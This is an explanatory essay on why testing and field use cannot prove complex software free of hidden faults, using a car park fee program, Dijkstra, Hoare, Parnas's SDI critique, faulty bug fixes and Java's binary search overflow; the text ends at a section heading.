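# Debugging by field use: why testing never establishes that a complex system is free of hidden errors

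## Faults, failures and the practice of debugging by use

Software usually becomes reliable through debugging by field use. Developers release a program, people use it for their own work, and sometimes it does something wrong. The developers trace each reported failure to a defect, repair it and release a new version, repeating this until failures are rare enough to accept. Much serious work depends on software debugged this way. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, cited telephone exchanges that ran on tens of millions of lines of code while engineers made thousands of changes a year. Yet developers can never establish through this practice that no defects remain. A very small program is enough to show why and to introduce the vocabulary of the subject.

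### A program with a rare fault

Suppose that a supermarket with an all-night car park charges €2 for each hour begun. The program at the exit barrier reads the arrival and departure times, in minutes since midnight, and works out the fee:

```
stay = departure - arrival
if stay < 0 then stay = stay + 1440
fee  = 2 * roundup(stay / 60)
```

The middle line handles cars that stay past midnight. If a driver arrives at 23:00 (minute 1,380) and leaves at 01:00 (minute 60), the subtraction gives −1,320 minutes, and the line adds the 1,440 minutes in a day to get the correct 120. But the program never reads the date, so a driver who arrives at 10:00 on Monday and leaves at 11:00 on Tuesday pays for one hour instead of 25.

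The missing date is a *fault*, a defect that can make a system behave wrongly under some condition. Programmers usually call it a bug. The bill for €2 instead of €50 is a *failure*, an occasion when the system visibly does something it should not. A *hidden fault* is one that has not yet caused a recognised failure. It can stay hidden through years of *field use*, meaning operation by real users on real tasks rather than in runs arranged by testers.

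The word "recognised" matters in that definition because sources differ on whether anyone has to notice a failure. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a failure as a run whose outputs do not conform to the requirements. In *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. The car park's undercharge is a failure by the first definition but not the second, because nobody perceives it. The driver who pays €2 has no reason to complain, and the supermarket sees only one more small payment among hundreds. Testing and field use both need an *oracle*, something that decides whether an output is right or wrong. An attendant who notes number plates and dates would do. Without an oracle, the program could undercharge drivers for years and nobody would record a failure.

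How often the program fails depends on how long customers park. An *operational profile* specifies how often each kind of input or situation occurs in a given use. If one car in 10,000 stays for 24 hours or more, the *failure rate* (the expected number of failures per input, or per hour, under a stated operational profile) is one in 10,000 stays. With 600 cars a day, the *mean time to failure*, the average running time before the next failure, is about seventeen days. If the same three-line program were sold to an airport where half the cars stay for more than a day, it would give half the customers a wrong bill, although nobody had altered it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe more generally, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment.

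The right measure of failure also depends on how the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini suggest failures per unit of time for a system that continuously controls a dangerous process. They suggest the probability of failure on demand for a nuclear reactor's emergency shut-down system, which has to act only when something else has gone wrong. For flight-control computers, they prefer a rate per flight to a rate per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

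### Why software does not fail like a bridge

Software does not wear out, burn out or deteriorate, as Lyu puts it, and its faults are design faults. A sound bridge can become unsound as its steel rusts and its cables fatigue, but the three lines of the car park program are the same on their millionth run as on their first. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls software "pure design", meaning that its unreliability always results from a human intellectual mistake. Every fault was present at release, except those introduced by later changes.

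Hardware can have design faults too. Lyu gives the example of the Pentium processor, which was subject to a massive recall in 1994 because of a fault in its division. Littlewood and Strigini criticize the advice to "build it in hardware instead". If the hardware has to do an equally complicated job, its designers have as many opportunities for error.

Littlewood gives two reasons for describing a program's failures with probabilities even if the program never changes. Nobody knows which inputs would make it fail, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive. The car park program contains no element of chance, and a 25-hour stay produces a wrong bill every time. Its failures are uncertain because the owner does not know about the fault and cannot predict how long drivers will stay.

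Software also differs from a bridge in how its behaviour varies from one case to the next. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contrasts digital systems with analog ones, whose behaviour can be described by continuous functions. In a continuous system, a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output, and so, Parnas writes, it can contain "no hidden surprises". An engineer who measures how far a beam bends under ten tonnes also learns something about how it would bend under nine tonnes or ten and a half, provided the beam stays within its normal operating range.

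Testers of the car park program have no such help. For a stay of 23 hours and 59 minutes it charges €48, which is correct. For a stay of 24 hours, the departure time equals the arrival time, so the program computes a stay of zero and charges nothing. A tester who had tried one hour, five hours, twelve hours and 23 hours 59 minutes would have seen four correct fees and no sign of the fault. Musa and Ackerman observe that a successful run and a failure may differ by a single input bit out of thousands. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra took the same view in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, defending his claim that computing has no meaningful measure by which small changes have small effects.

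This deprives software engineers of one of the best precautions used in older branches of engineering. Hoare describes how a civil engineer calculates the worst load on a beam, then builds the beam at least twice as strong if the money allows. This works because load is an identifiable stress and extra strength adds margin. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events. Making the barrier computer twice as fast would not help the driver who stays 25 hours. Hoare sees something like a safety factor in redundant checks and generous allocation of memory, though he admits that nobody has a clear way to quantify it.

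Software is hard to test because of its many states as well as its discreteness. Parnas notes that engineers built reliable discrete systems before digital computers because those systems had few enough states to test every one. Computer circuitry has a vast number of states, but manufacturers assemble much of it from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can analyse and test completely. Software has far more states than the non-repetitive parts of a computer, and programmers seldom have a reason to write it as many copies of one small piece.

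### What Dijkstra meant

The best-known statement about the limits of testing is Dijkstra's remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." Dijkstra presents this as a corollary to an argument about how anyone could come to trust a mechanism, though people usually quote the line alone, as pessimism.

Dijkstra's example is a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying every possible multiplication would have taken more than 10,000 years, so in its entire life the circuit would carry out only a negligible fraction of them. It still had to get all of them right, because nobody knew in advance which ones it would have to do, and because a programmer who writes "the product" wants to reason about products without thinking of particular numbers. An examiner who treats the circuit as a black box,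 looking only at what goes in and what comes out, can test only a sample, which can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to take the circuit's structure into account. He wanted programmers to write programs whose structure made a convincing demonstration of correctness possible.

Two of his other texts support this reading. In the working paper *Structured programming*, dated August 1969, he went straight from the same sentence to the conclusion that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he said that testing can show the presence of bugs "very effectively". He accepted testing as a way of finding faults, although he thought the time was better spent preventing them.

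The word "never" is a little too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, named after Dijkstra's line, lists some exceptions. If there are few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a program that handles one member of a class correctly will handle them all, and then test one member of each class. The second method is close to what Dijkstra recommended, because the proof has to come from the program's structure.

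Even a program small enough to test exhaustively can have a fault that the tests miss. The car park program accepts 1,440 possible arrival times and 1,440 departure times, and a computer could test all 2,073,600 pairs very quickly. But if the testers had worked out the correct fees on the assumption that nobody stays for a full day, every pair would pass. The program does not read how many days a car has stayed, and the testers' list of correct fees would omit this too. The newsletter essay makes a similar point about proofs, which establish that a program conforms to its specification, although the specification may be wrong or incomplete.

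### Three claims about a system

Dijkstra's sentence is about the absence of bugs, but people also invoke it against weaker or narrower claims, where it has much less force. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must be explicit. At least three claims need separating.

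Dijkstra had in mind the claim that no fault exists, which is false for the car park program. Littlewood allows that someone might credibly make this claim about a system so simple that a person could argue it is completely correct, but only if the requirements are also extremely simple and the system implements them completely and accurately.

**Failures are rarer than a stated rate in a stated use.** If an attendant at the supermarket checks 3,000 departures and finds every fee correct, the owner can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one fee in 1,000 is wrong, as long as later cars resemble those checked. If one fee in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. The claim is true in this case, since the actual rate is one in 10,000.

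Yet the fault was in the program throughout. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a run of 3,000 correct fees has a probability of about 74 per cent, so the attendant was likely to see nothing wrong. A perfect program would certainly have produced the same record. These probabilities are too close for the owner to learn much from the record about whether a fault exists, although it is good evidence about the failure rate. Musa and Ackerman recommend similar caution. In their example, an engineer concedes that nobody can be absolutely certain the software will never fail, then claims 95 per cent confidence that, in a defined environment, the probability of 1,000 hours without a failure is at least 0.995.

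**The fault cannot cause overcharging.** The supermarket may care less about lost income than about overcharging its customers. A low failure rate does not exclude overcharging, because the rate counts all failures equally unless the engineers define classes of severity, as Musa and Ackerman advise. The program text can rule out overcharging even though the program has a fault. The computed stay always equals the true stay minus some number of whole days, so the fee can be too low but never too high.

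The arithmetic in the argument is sound, but the argument assumes that the clock runs evenly, which the supermarket's clock does not always do. On the autumn night when clocks go back from 03:00 to 02:00, a driver who arrives at 02:50 and leaves twenty minutes later departs at 02:10 by the clock. The program computes −40 minutes, adds 1,440 and charges €48 for a €2 stay.

### The practitioners' reply

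Many software developers accept Dijkstra's sentence but think it matters little. The University of Washington's lecture slide *Confidence* calls the observation "accurate, but largely immaterial", because the objective of testing is to build confidence, even in safety-critical applications. No method gives certainty, since inspectors overlook things and a proof can inherit a mistaken specification. Developers must therefore decide how much risk to remove and how much to spend removing it. Musa and Ackerman suggest choosing the failure rate that minimises the combined cost of testing before release and failures afterwards. The newsletter essay favours testing over proof on practical grounds, arguing that even a little testing may find a real fault, while a little formal verification gains hardly anything.

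Hoare's version of the reply carries particular weight because he had spent much of his career on methods for proving programs correct. He wrote that, by crude estimates, professionally written programs reached the customer with between one and ten errors per thousand lines, so a program of a million lines would contain thousands. Yet he cited an analysis by Mackenzie which found that software errors explained only ten or so of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Part of Hoare's explanation is that a test of a product is really a test of the methods that produced it. When a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, its success is evidence that the team designed and reviewed it well, which gives indirect grounds for trusting code that the tests did not reach.

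Hoare and Dijkstra may not disagree much about whether large programs contain faults. Dijkstra calculated that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the program is correct with a probability of something like *p* to the power *N*. With 1,000 components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, that is about 37 per cent. Hoare would probably accept this calculation, since his own error counts imply that a faultless large program is almost impossible. His evidence is about how seldom the remaining faults do serious damage.

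The good record that Hoare describes is evidence about the systems of his day. Littlewood, writing in the same year as Hoare, agreed that catastrophic failures from software had been surprisingly rare, but thought it rash to assume that future systems would deserve the same trust. Much of that record also depended on engineers who could keep correcting a product after its release. Parnas doubted that missile-defence software could ever be trustworthy, partly because a short nuclear war would give nobody the chance to correct it.

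## How field use finds and repairs faults

A repair starts when a user meets a case the testers missed. In the car park, that user is the driver who gets a €48 bill for twenty minutes' parking on the night the clocks go back. She complains to the attendant, who passes the complaint to the programmer. The programmer then has to reproduce the failure, find its cause, change the program, test the change and install it at the barrier. Any of these steps can fail, and the fault then usually stays in the program.

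### From a rare case to a report

Users run released software in far more situations than testers can arrange, because there are far more users than testers. The blog post *lifetime of coding mistakes in the linux kernel* (2025) makes this point about the core of the Linux operating system. The group working with a version before release is probably tiny compared with the group running it afterwards, so users are likely to report more faults once it is released.

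A failure helps developers find a fault only if someone notices and reports it, and drivers don't complain when they are charged too little. A failure may also appear long after the damage that caused it. A program may damage a stored record in March and crash in June, when it next reads that record, and by then nobody connects the two events.

Even people who notice a failure often do not report it. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 systems made by Tandem, a manufacturer of fault-tolerant computers. The 166 reports implied that a system failed on average once every 7.8 years. After interviewing a sample of customers, Gray concluded that they had reported only about half of their failures, which reduced the estimate to 3.8 years. Customers reported almost every failure that Tandem had caused,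 but Gray guessed that they reported only 30 per cent of those caused by their own application programs. He also suspected that operators kept quiet about outages they had caused.

### Failures that do not repeat

Suppose the driver's complaint gives her arrival time, departure time and the fee. The programmer enters 02:50 and 02:10 and gets €48, which is the correct fee for a car that stays until 02:10 the next day. The program appears to be working unless someone mentions the date.

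Other failures depend on conditions that no user could report, such as the exact timing of two operations or the way a program laid out its data in memory. Gray calls these faults "Heisenbugs", after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because they go away when a programmer looks at them. A "Bohrbug", named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes the same failure every time. Bruce Lindsay, an IBM database specialist who was there when the word Heisenbug was coined, explains why Heisenbugs disappear in an interview quoted in Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs*. The programmer turns on tracing or changes a setting to see what is going wrong, and that change is enough to stop the failure.

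Many Heisenbugs are *race conditions*, faults that show only when events occur in a particular order or within a narrow window of time. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, by Gong, Lin and colleagues, still describes faults of this type as notoriously difficult to detect and diagnose.

Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, since reviewers, testers and early users have already found the ones that cause a failure every time. He checked this against the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected an error, it stopped and a partner process tried the operation again. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too, which happened with only one fault in 132.

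That ratio measures only whether a second attempt succeeded, and a patient engineer might still have reproduced some of the other 131 failures. It also comes from a single program. Gray cites a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running in 76 per cent of the cases they handled, which suggests a less extreme ratio.

Gray concluded that a system that retries failed operations can run well despite its faults. He guessed that one fault per thousand lines survived Tandem's checks, which would leave several thousand in its four million lines, yet software stopped a given system only about once in 50 years. But when a retry succeeds, the user sees no failure and reports nothing, so the fault remains unless an engineer reads the error log.

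With enough machines, engineers can sometimes diagnose a failure that they couldn't explain from any single machine. InfoQ's *Bugs and Hotfixes* describes how OpenAI investigated crashes in ChatGPT's data infrastructure. Engineers found that what looked like one bug was two when they stopped examining crashes one at a time and looked for patterns across all of them. One machine was silently corrupting data, and a software library called GNU libunwind had an 18-year-old race condition that could cause trouble only during a single machine instruction.

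### Repairs that add faults

Once the programmer learns that the €48 bill is from the night of the clock change, she may write a repair that covers only that night. The new version checks the calendar and, on that date, adds 60 minutes to a negative stay instead of 1,440. When she tests it on the reported case, the subtraction gives −40 minutes, the new line changes this to 20, and the fee is the correct €2.

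Suppose a driver arrives at 23:00 on the Saturday and leaves at 01:00 on the Sunday, before the clocks change. The subtraction gives −1,320, the new line makes it −1,260, and the program computes a fee of minus €42. The repair has added a fault and left the old one in place for cars that stay more than a day. The programmer would have fixed both by storing each arrival and departure as the number of minutes since one fixed moment. But the complaint was about the clock change, and nobody had complained about long stays.

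Professional repairs go wrong in much the same way. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a fault in the Linux file system XFS, which read a count from the disk without checking whether it was too large. The first patch rejected any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count in a variable that could also hold negative numbers, so it could misread a very large count as a negative one, which passed the check because it was below the maximum. Eighteen days later, a second patch changed the variable's type.

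The best-known study of such mistakes, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), sampled fixes for faults found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Fixes for concurrency faults, which involve the order in which simultaneous operations happen, were the most likely to be incorrect, at 39 per cent. Developers who had never before touched the files concerned made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes. This suggests that inexperience was a cause only if such developers made a smaller share of the correct fixes.

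Other counts are lower. A blog post about the study, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), quotes an estimate by the software analyst Capers Jones that roughly 7 per cent of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20 per cent in very complex and badly structured applications. In the largest recent measurement, *RippleGUItester* (2026), Su, Pradel and Chen examined 97,347 changes made to the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025. Of these, 11,910, or 12.2 per cent, introduced new bugs despite automated tests and code review. One change corrected the address of the page that lists saved passwords but made the page open in the wrong window when a user reached it from a pop-up. Another restored a missing scrollbar on the settings page but made the search box jump whenever a search found nothing.

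The Firefox figure covers new features as well as repairs, and it is probably an underestimate, since developers never find some bugs and never trace others to the change responsible. Qi and colleagues counted only security repairs. Among 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software, they found 641 with an incomplete first fix and 119 with a fix that introduced a bug, together about 3 per cent. This is a minimum, because the count includes a faulty fix only if somebody discovered the mistake and the public database links the later patch to the same vulnerability. The studies count different things, so they cannot show whether repairs have become safer since 2011.

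Developers make progress as long as each repair adds fewer than one fault on average, which is true even at the worst of these rates. If one repair in five leaves or adds a single fault, 100 faults need 100 repairs, plus 20 more for the mistakes in those, plus 4 more, and so on, for a total of 125. At the 39 per cent that Yin and colleagues found for concurrency faults, the total is about 164. These totals count all faults equally, but a repair may remove a fault that affected one user a year and add one that affects thousands every day.

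Developers also add faults when they extend a program. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) cites two earlier studies of *regressions*, faults that break something that used to work. About half of 5,741 Linux bug reports were regressions, as were 51 per cent of the bugs in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Much of field debugging therefore consists of fixing faults introduced by earlier changes.

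### Releasing the repair

Developers can limit the harm from a bad repair with a *staged release*, in which they give the new version to a few users first and widen access if no problems appear. Linux long had an informal version of this, which the programmer Eric Raymond describes in his essay *Release Early, Release Often*. Its version numbers showed users the latest "stable" release, so they could choose between that and a newer one with more features and more risk.

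The first stage of a gradual release catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a company with 1,000 car parks installs a new version in one of them for a week, during which 4,200 cars leave. A new fault that affects one stay in 100 would produce about 42 wrong fees, but one that affects one stay in 10,000 would have only a 34 per cent chance of producing any. If the company installed the faulty clock-change repair in November, no trial would expose it until the following October.

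Delaying a repair out of caution leaves users with the fault. Gray reports that a high percentage of outages at Tandem's customers came from known faults for which a fix existed but had not yet reached the failing system. But new products had caused a third of all the outages in his sample, and maintenance had caused a third of the rest. He summed up the conflicting advice as "never change it and change it ASAP!" The Tandem study he cites recommended installing a software fix only if the fault was already causing outages, and otherwise waiting for the next major release. That makes sense for most faults, since a customer who has not yet encountered a rare one probably never will. It is poor advice for security faults, because attackers seek them out. Qi and colleagues note that a patch in a public code repository can give attackers clues.

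### Do enough users make every bug shallow?

Raymond's essay also gives the most optimistic account of field debugging: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who in the early 1990s sometimes released a new kernel more than once a day. His more careful version is that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be characterised quickly and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Raymond argued that each additional user stresses the program in a different way, and each developer brings different tools to the problem. They can also work in parallel with little coordination.

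Torvalds corrected the first wording, which suggested that one person would both find and understand a problem. In his experience, one person finds the problem and somebody else understands it, and finding it is harder.

The car park example shows why that correction matters. If all 1,000 sites run the original program with 600 cars a day each, about 60 drivers a day pay too little for a long stay, and the company hears from none of them. On the night the clocks go back, the same customers would report the €48 bills within hours. More users produce more failures, but that doesn't help to find a fault if nobody recognises the failures it causes. Raymond had in mind contributors who chose to take part, could read the code and often proposed a fix, whereas most users of most software can't read the code or propose a fix.

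Raymond's main evidence for Linus's law was that Linux ran for months or years without stopping. He argued that if the law were false, a system with such complexity and so many contributors should at some point have collapsed. But long uptimes show only that failures are rare. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* gives more direct evidence. An average of more than two years is hard to reconcile with the law's claim that bugs are found "quickly", and it covers only the bugs that somebody eventually found. The article also mentions a 2024 fix to the kernel's network-filtering code that a security researcher found a year later to be incomplete.

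Linux developers do much better with regressions. According to *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (2024), they fixed the regressions tracked between 2021 and 2024 in less than a month on average. A regression is relatively easy to recognise because the user remembers that the feature used to work. The contrast supports Torvalds's view that finding the problem is the harder part.

### Parnas and the missile shield

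The hardest test of these ideas was a missile defence system that could not be used in the field before the day it was needed. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to develop one. Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined its computing panel. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter.

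Parnas wrote that programming is a trial-and-error craft and that nobody expects a program to be right the first time. Programmers spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. Managers release it when new errors turn up at a rate they find acceptably low, though this doesn't show that the program is correct. Users learn to expect errors and to avoid them until a better version arrives.

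The armed forces also debugged software in the field. They flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas held that software becomes reliable only through such changes in the field. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flights that closely imitated combat, and faults still appeared in battle.

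An SDI system would get neither realistic tests nor a period of correction. Its first real use would be in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could change the program. The task was also unusually hard to prepare for. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but its designers could not know how either would behave, and the enemy could alter them on the day of the attack. The software would also run on a network under attack, so the designers could not know which computers and sensors would still be working.

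Parnas then considered what might replace field experience. Better engineering methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and engineers applied those methods successfully only after building similar systems. Nobody had yet built a system like this one. A mathematical proof would need an exact specification, which could not be written for an unknown attack. He concluded that no one could ever have confidence in the system. A year later, in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that the United States could not abandon deterrence if nobody trusted the defence.

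*Computing for SDI*, a rebuttal that the computer scientist John McCarthy drafted in the summer of 1985, argues that no law of computer science prevents a program from being reliable just because nobody can test it in wartime conditions. He noted that many programs already contain parts for emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. He argued that engineers could build simulations more demanding than the real world and prove parts of the program correct. He cited the program with which AT&T introduced electronic telephone switching, which had about as many instructions as the ten million predicted for SDI. It worked when engineers turned it on, although they had never tested it from end to end. He added that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack.

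McCarthy was right that no such law exists, but Parnas's argument does not depend on one. Parnas could accept that an SDI program might happen to work and still deny that anyone would have grounds to rely on it beforehand. The telephone example is evidence that a large program can work at first use, but AT&T's engineers understood telephone calls well and could correct the program once it was running, and callers were not trying to defeat it. Simulation helps least with what Parnas saw as the greatest difficulty, because its designers have to guess what the enemy will do. McCarthy's strongest point is about deterrence, since a defence that stopped only some missiles might still deter an attacker. But such a defence would not meet Reagan's aim of replacing deterrence altogether.

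Twenty years later, Halpern wrote in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (2005) that after some real-world use, software is "usually one of the most dependable components of any engineering project". He thought its most important quality was that it always gives the same response to the same input. Halpern, who had programmed for almost fifty years, blamed buggy software on customers who would not pay for anything better. He estimated that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost nearly $2,000 instead of $200. He argued that a government that cared enough could pay for exhaustive testing and for tools that prevent whole classes of common bugs.

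Halpern uses "dependability" to mean consistency, so the car park program counts as dependable even though it undercharges every driver who stays for 25 hours. His claim also starts from "real-world experience", which Parnas thought SDI would lack, and he concedes that every revision makes a program untried again. His remaining argument is that money and better tools could make up for the missing experience, and it rests mainly on the record of other large projects, such as the space shuttle, which engineers could test in conditions much closer to real use.

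Later events suggest that Parnas was right about the importance of time. Rebecca Slayton, in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, describes six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as they crossed the International Date Line. In clear weather the pilots followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, and engineers fixed the fault within 48 hours. The designers of the Patriot missile-defence system had assumed that it would run for a few hours at a time, but in the 1991 Gulf War it ran for days, and its software built up a timing error. On 25 February, the day before the corrected software arrived, a Patriot battery missed a Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia.

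The Patriot's engineers had twelve years to work on it before its next major war, in Iraq in 2003. According to the US Army, the newer version stopped all nine missiles heading for places it defended. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, and a Pentagon task force traced these mistakes partly to software that identified friendly aircraft poorly.

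## Why no practical set of tests covers every case

Faults reach users because testers can try only a small part of what a program may have to do. Suppose a computer can run and check a billion tests a second. It could try all 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) of a function of one 32-bit number in about four seconds. Trying every input, which testers call *exhaustive testing*, would take about 585 years for a function of two 32-bit numbers and about 10²² years for a function of two 64-bit numbers.

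Faster computers make larger exhaustive tests practical. Dijkstra expected that testing every multiplication of two 27-bit numbers would take more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, it would take 208 days, and a thousand computers sharing the work would finish in five hours. But each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

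### Branches, loops and stored data

Most programs also contain conditions that decide which instruction comes next. A *path* is one route through a program from start to finish, and each yes-or-no condition can double the number of paths. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that real software has about one such condition every ten lines. A 1,000-line program would then have about 100 conditions and as many as 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Testing that many paths at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

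Symons and Horner put the practical limit for exhaustive testing at about 300 lines, because they think testers could try every path through a program of that length in five to ten years, at one path a second. But the 30 conditions in such a program give about 1.1 billion paths, ten times as many as they state, and testing them all would take 34 years. This error hardly affects their argument, since testing a billion times faster would allow only 30 more conditions, or another 300 lines.

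Doubling the number of paths at every condition can give too high a count, because two conditions that test the same thing allow only two paths, not four. For loops, the count is too low. Suppose the car park's owner adds a routine that goes through the day's 600 stays and discounts some of them. The routine contains one condition, but the program evaluates it 600 times, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁸⁰.

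Stored data multiplies the cases again, because the result then depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A computer could test all 2,073,600 pairs of arrival and departure times in about two milliseconds. If the fee also depended on the customer's previous stay, the same computer would need 72 minutes, and if it depended on the previous two stays, 283 years.

### Coverage, and a fault in Java's binary search

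Since testers cannot try everything, they often measure how much of the program their tests reach. *Statement coverage* is the share of instructions the tests execute, *branch coverage* is the share of condition outcomes they produce, and *path coverage* is the share of paths they follow. In practice, testers try to exercise every logical function of the program at least once, according to *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019). A typical function has about ten conditions, so it may have a thousand paths.

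A low coverage figure is useful because it identifies code that no test has run. A high figure is much weaker evidence that the tests are adequate. The car park program has one condition and two paths. A stay from 10:00 to 11:00 follows one path, and a stay from 23:00 to 01:00 follows the other. These two tests give complete coverage by all three measures and produce correct fees, even though the program cannot count the days in a longer stay.

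The same thing happened in a routine that programmers all over the world relied on. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a fault in the binary search he had written for the standard library of the programming language Java. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value and repeating the process on the other half. In outline, the program repeats these steps until it finds the value or has nothing left to search:

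```
mid = (low + high) / 2
if a[mid] = key then return mid
if a[mid] < key then low = mid + 1
if a[mid] > key then high = mid - 1
```

The fault is in the top line. Java stores each position as a 32-bit number, which can be no larger than 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.5 billion, the midpoint should be 1.35 billion. But their sum, 2.7 billion, is too large, so Java stores −1,594,967,296 instead and halves it to get −797,483,648. No array has a negative position, so the program stops with an error.

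This can happen only in an array with more than about a billion entries, and only in some searches. In an array of 1.5 billion entries, any search that continues into the upper half fails at its second step, but searches in the lower half work. A search of a short array can execute the same lines, so programmers had run the faulty line many times before it broke someone's program, about nine years after Bloch wrote it.

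Bloch had learned the routine from Jon Bentley, whose textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same fault for two decades. Bentley had tested his version and proved it correct, but his proof assumed that the line computes an average, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but not always of 32-bit integers. Bloch writes that arrays of a billion entries were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. *A Survey of Binary Search* mentions many later discussions of whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type.

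The fix is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never exceeds `high`. Bloch also proposed a fix for C and C++, but it was faulty because it added two signed numbers whose sum could be too large, and the C standard leaves the result undefined in that case. He corrected it in February 2008, after an engineer at Nokia pointed out the mistake.

### When a set of tests is enough

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, showed that a small set of tests can be enough to prove a program correct. They defined two properties that a rule for choosing tests should have. A rule is *valid* if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one set of tests that follows the rule exposes it. A rule is *reliable* if the sets that follow it either all pass or all fail. If a rule has both properties and one of its sets passes, the program is correct, because a fault would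 have made at least one set fail, and therefore all of them.

In the car park example, "any three stays" is a valid rule but not a reliable one, because the result depends on whether the tester happens to include a long stay. "Any three stays of less than 24 hours, on ordinary days" is reliable but not valid, because every set passes and none exposes the fault. A rule requiring at least one stay of 24 hours or more would be both valid and reliable, but a tester would think of it only if she already suspected that the program mishandled long stays. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that their theorem is useful in practice only if someone can show that the tests are reliable.

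In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) called a set of tests reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has such a set, because one input that an incorrect program gets wrong is enough, and a correct program needs no tests. The difficulty is finding the set without already knowing whether the program is correct. Howden proved that no mechanical procedure that always finishes can produce a reliable set for every program.

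The result follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program Q, we can write a program P that reads a number *n*, runs Q for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If P's specification requires it to output 0 every time, P is correct only if Q never stops. A procedure that always supplied reliable tests would supply them for P, and running them would show whether Q ever stops. Turing's proof therefore rules out such a procedure.

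Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a tester could go through them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, far too many to test in practice.

Howden's result rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but a particular program may still have a sufficient set of tests, and a procedure may still work for a limited class of programs. Testers can try every case if the program is small enough, and some designers keep programs small for this reason. Symons and Horner say that typical pacemaker software has very few paths by design, because an untested path might disturb the patient's heartbeat. They add that experimental pacemakers controlled over the internet no longer have this advantage.

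Testers can also use what they know about a program's structure. If the code shows that the output is a straight-line function of one input, correct results for two different inputs establish that it is the right line. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, applies the same idea to programs whose control structure has a limited number of states, such as one that controls a barrier that is either open or closed. Testers can try each event in each state and check which state follows. This guarantees only that the control structure is correct, so the program may still charge the wrong fee even if the barrier opens and closes correctly.

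*Weak Mutation Testing and Completeness of Test Sets* (Howden, 1982) describes tests for particular kinds of common mistake. A programmer might type `stay <= 0` in the car park program where she meant `stay < 0`. The intended program charges nothing for a car that arrives and leaves within the same minute, but the mistyped one charges €48, so testing this case rules out that mistake. The test doesn't show whether the program counts days.

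### Knowing the right answer

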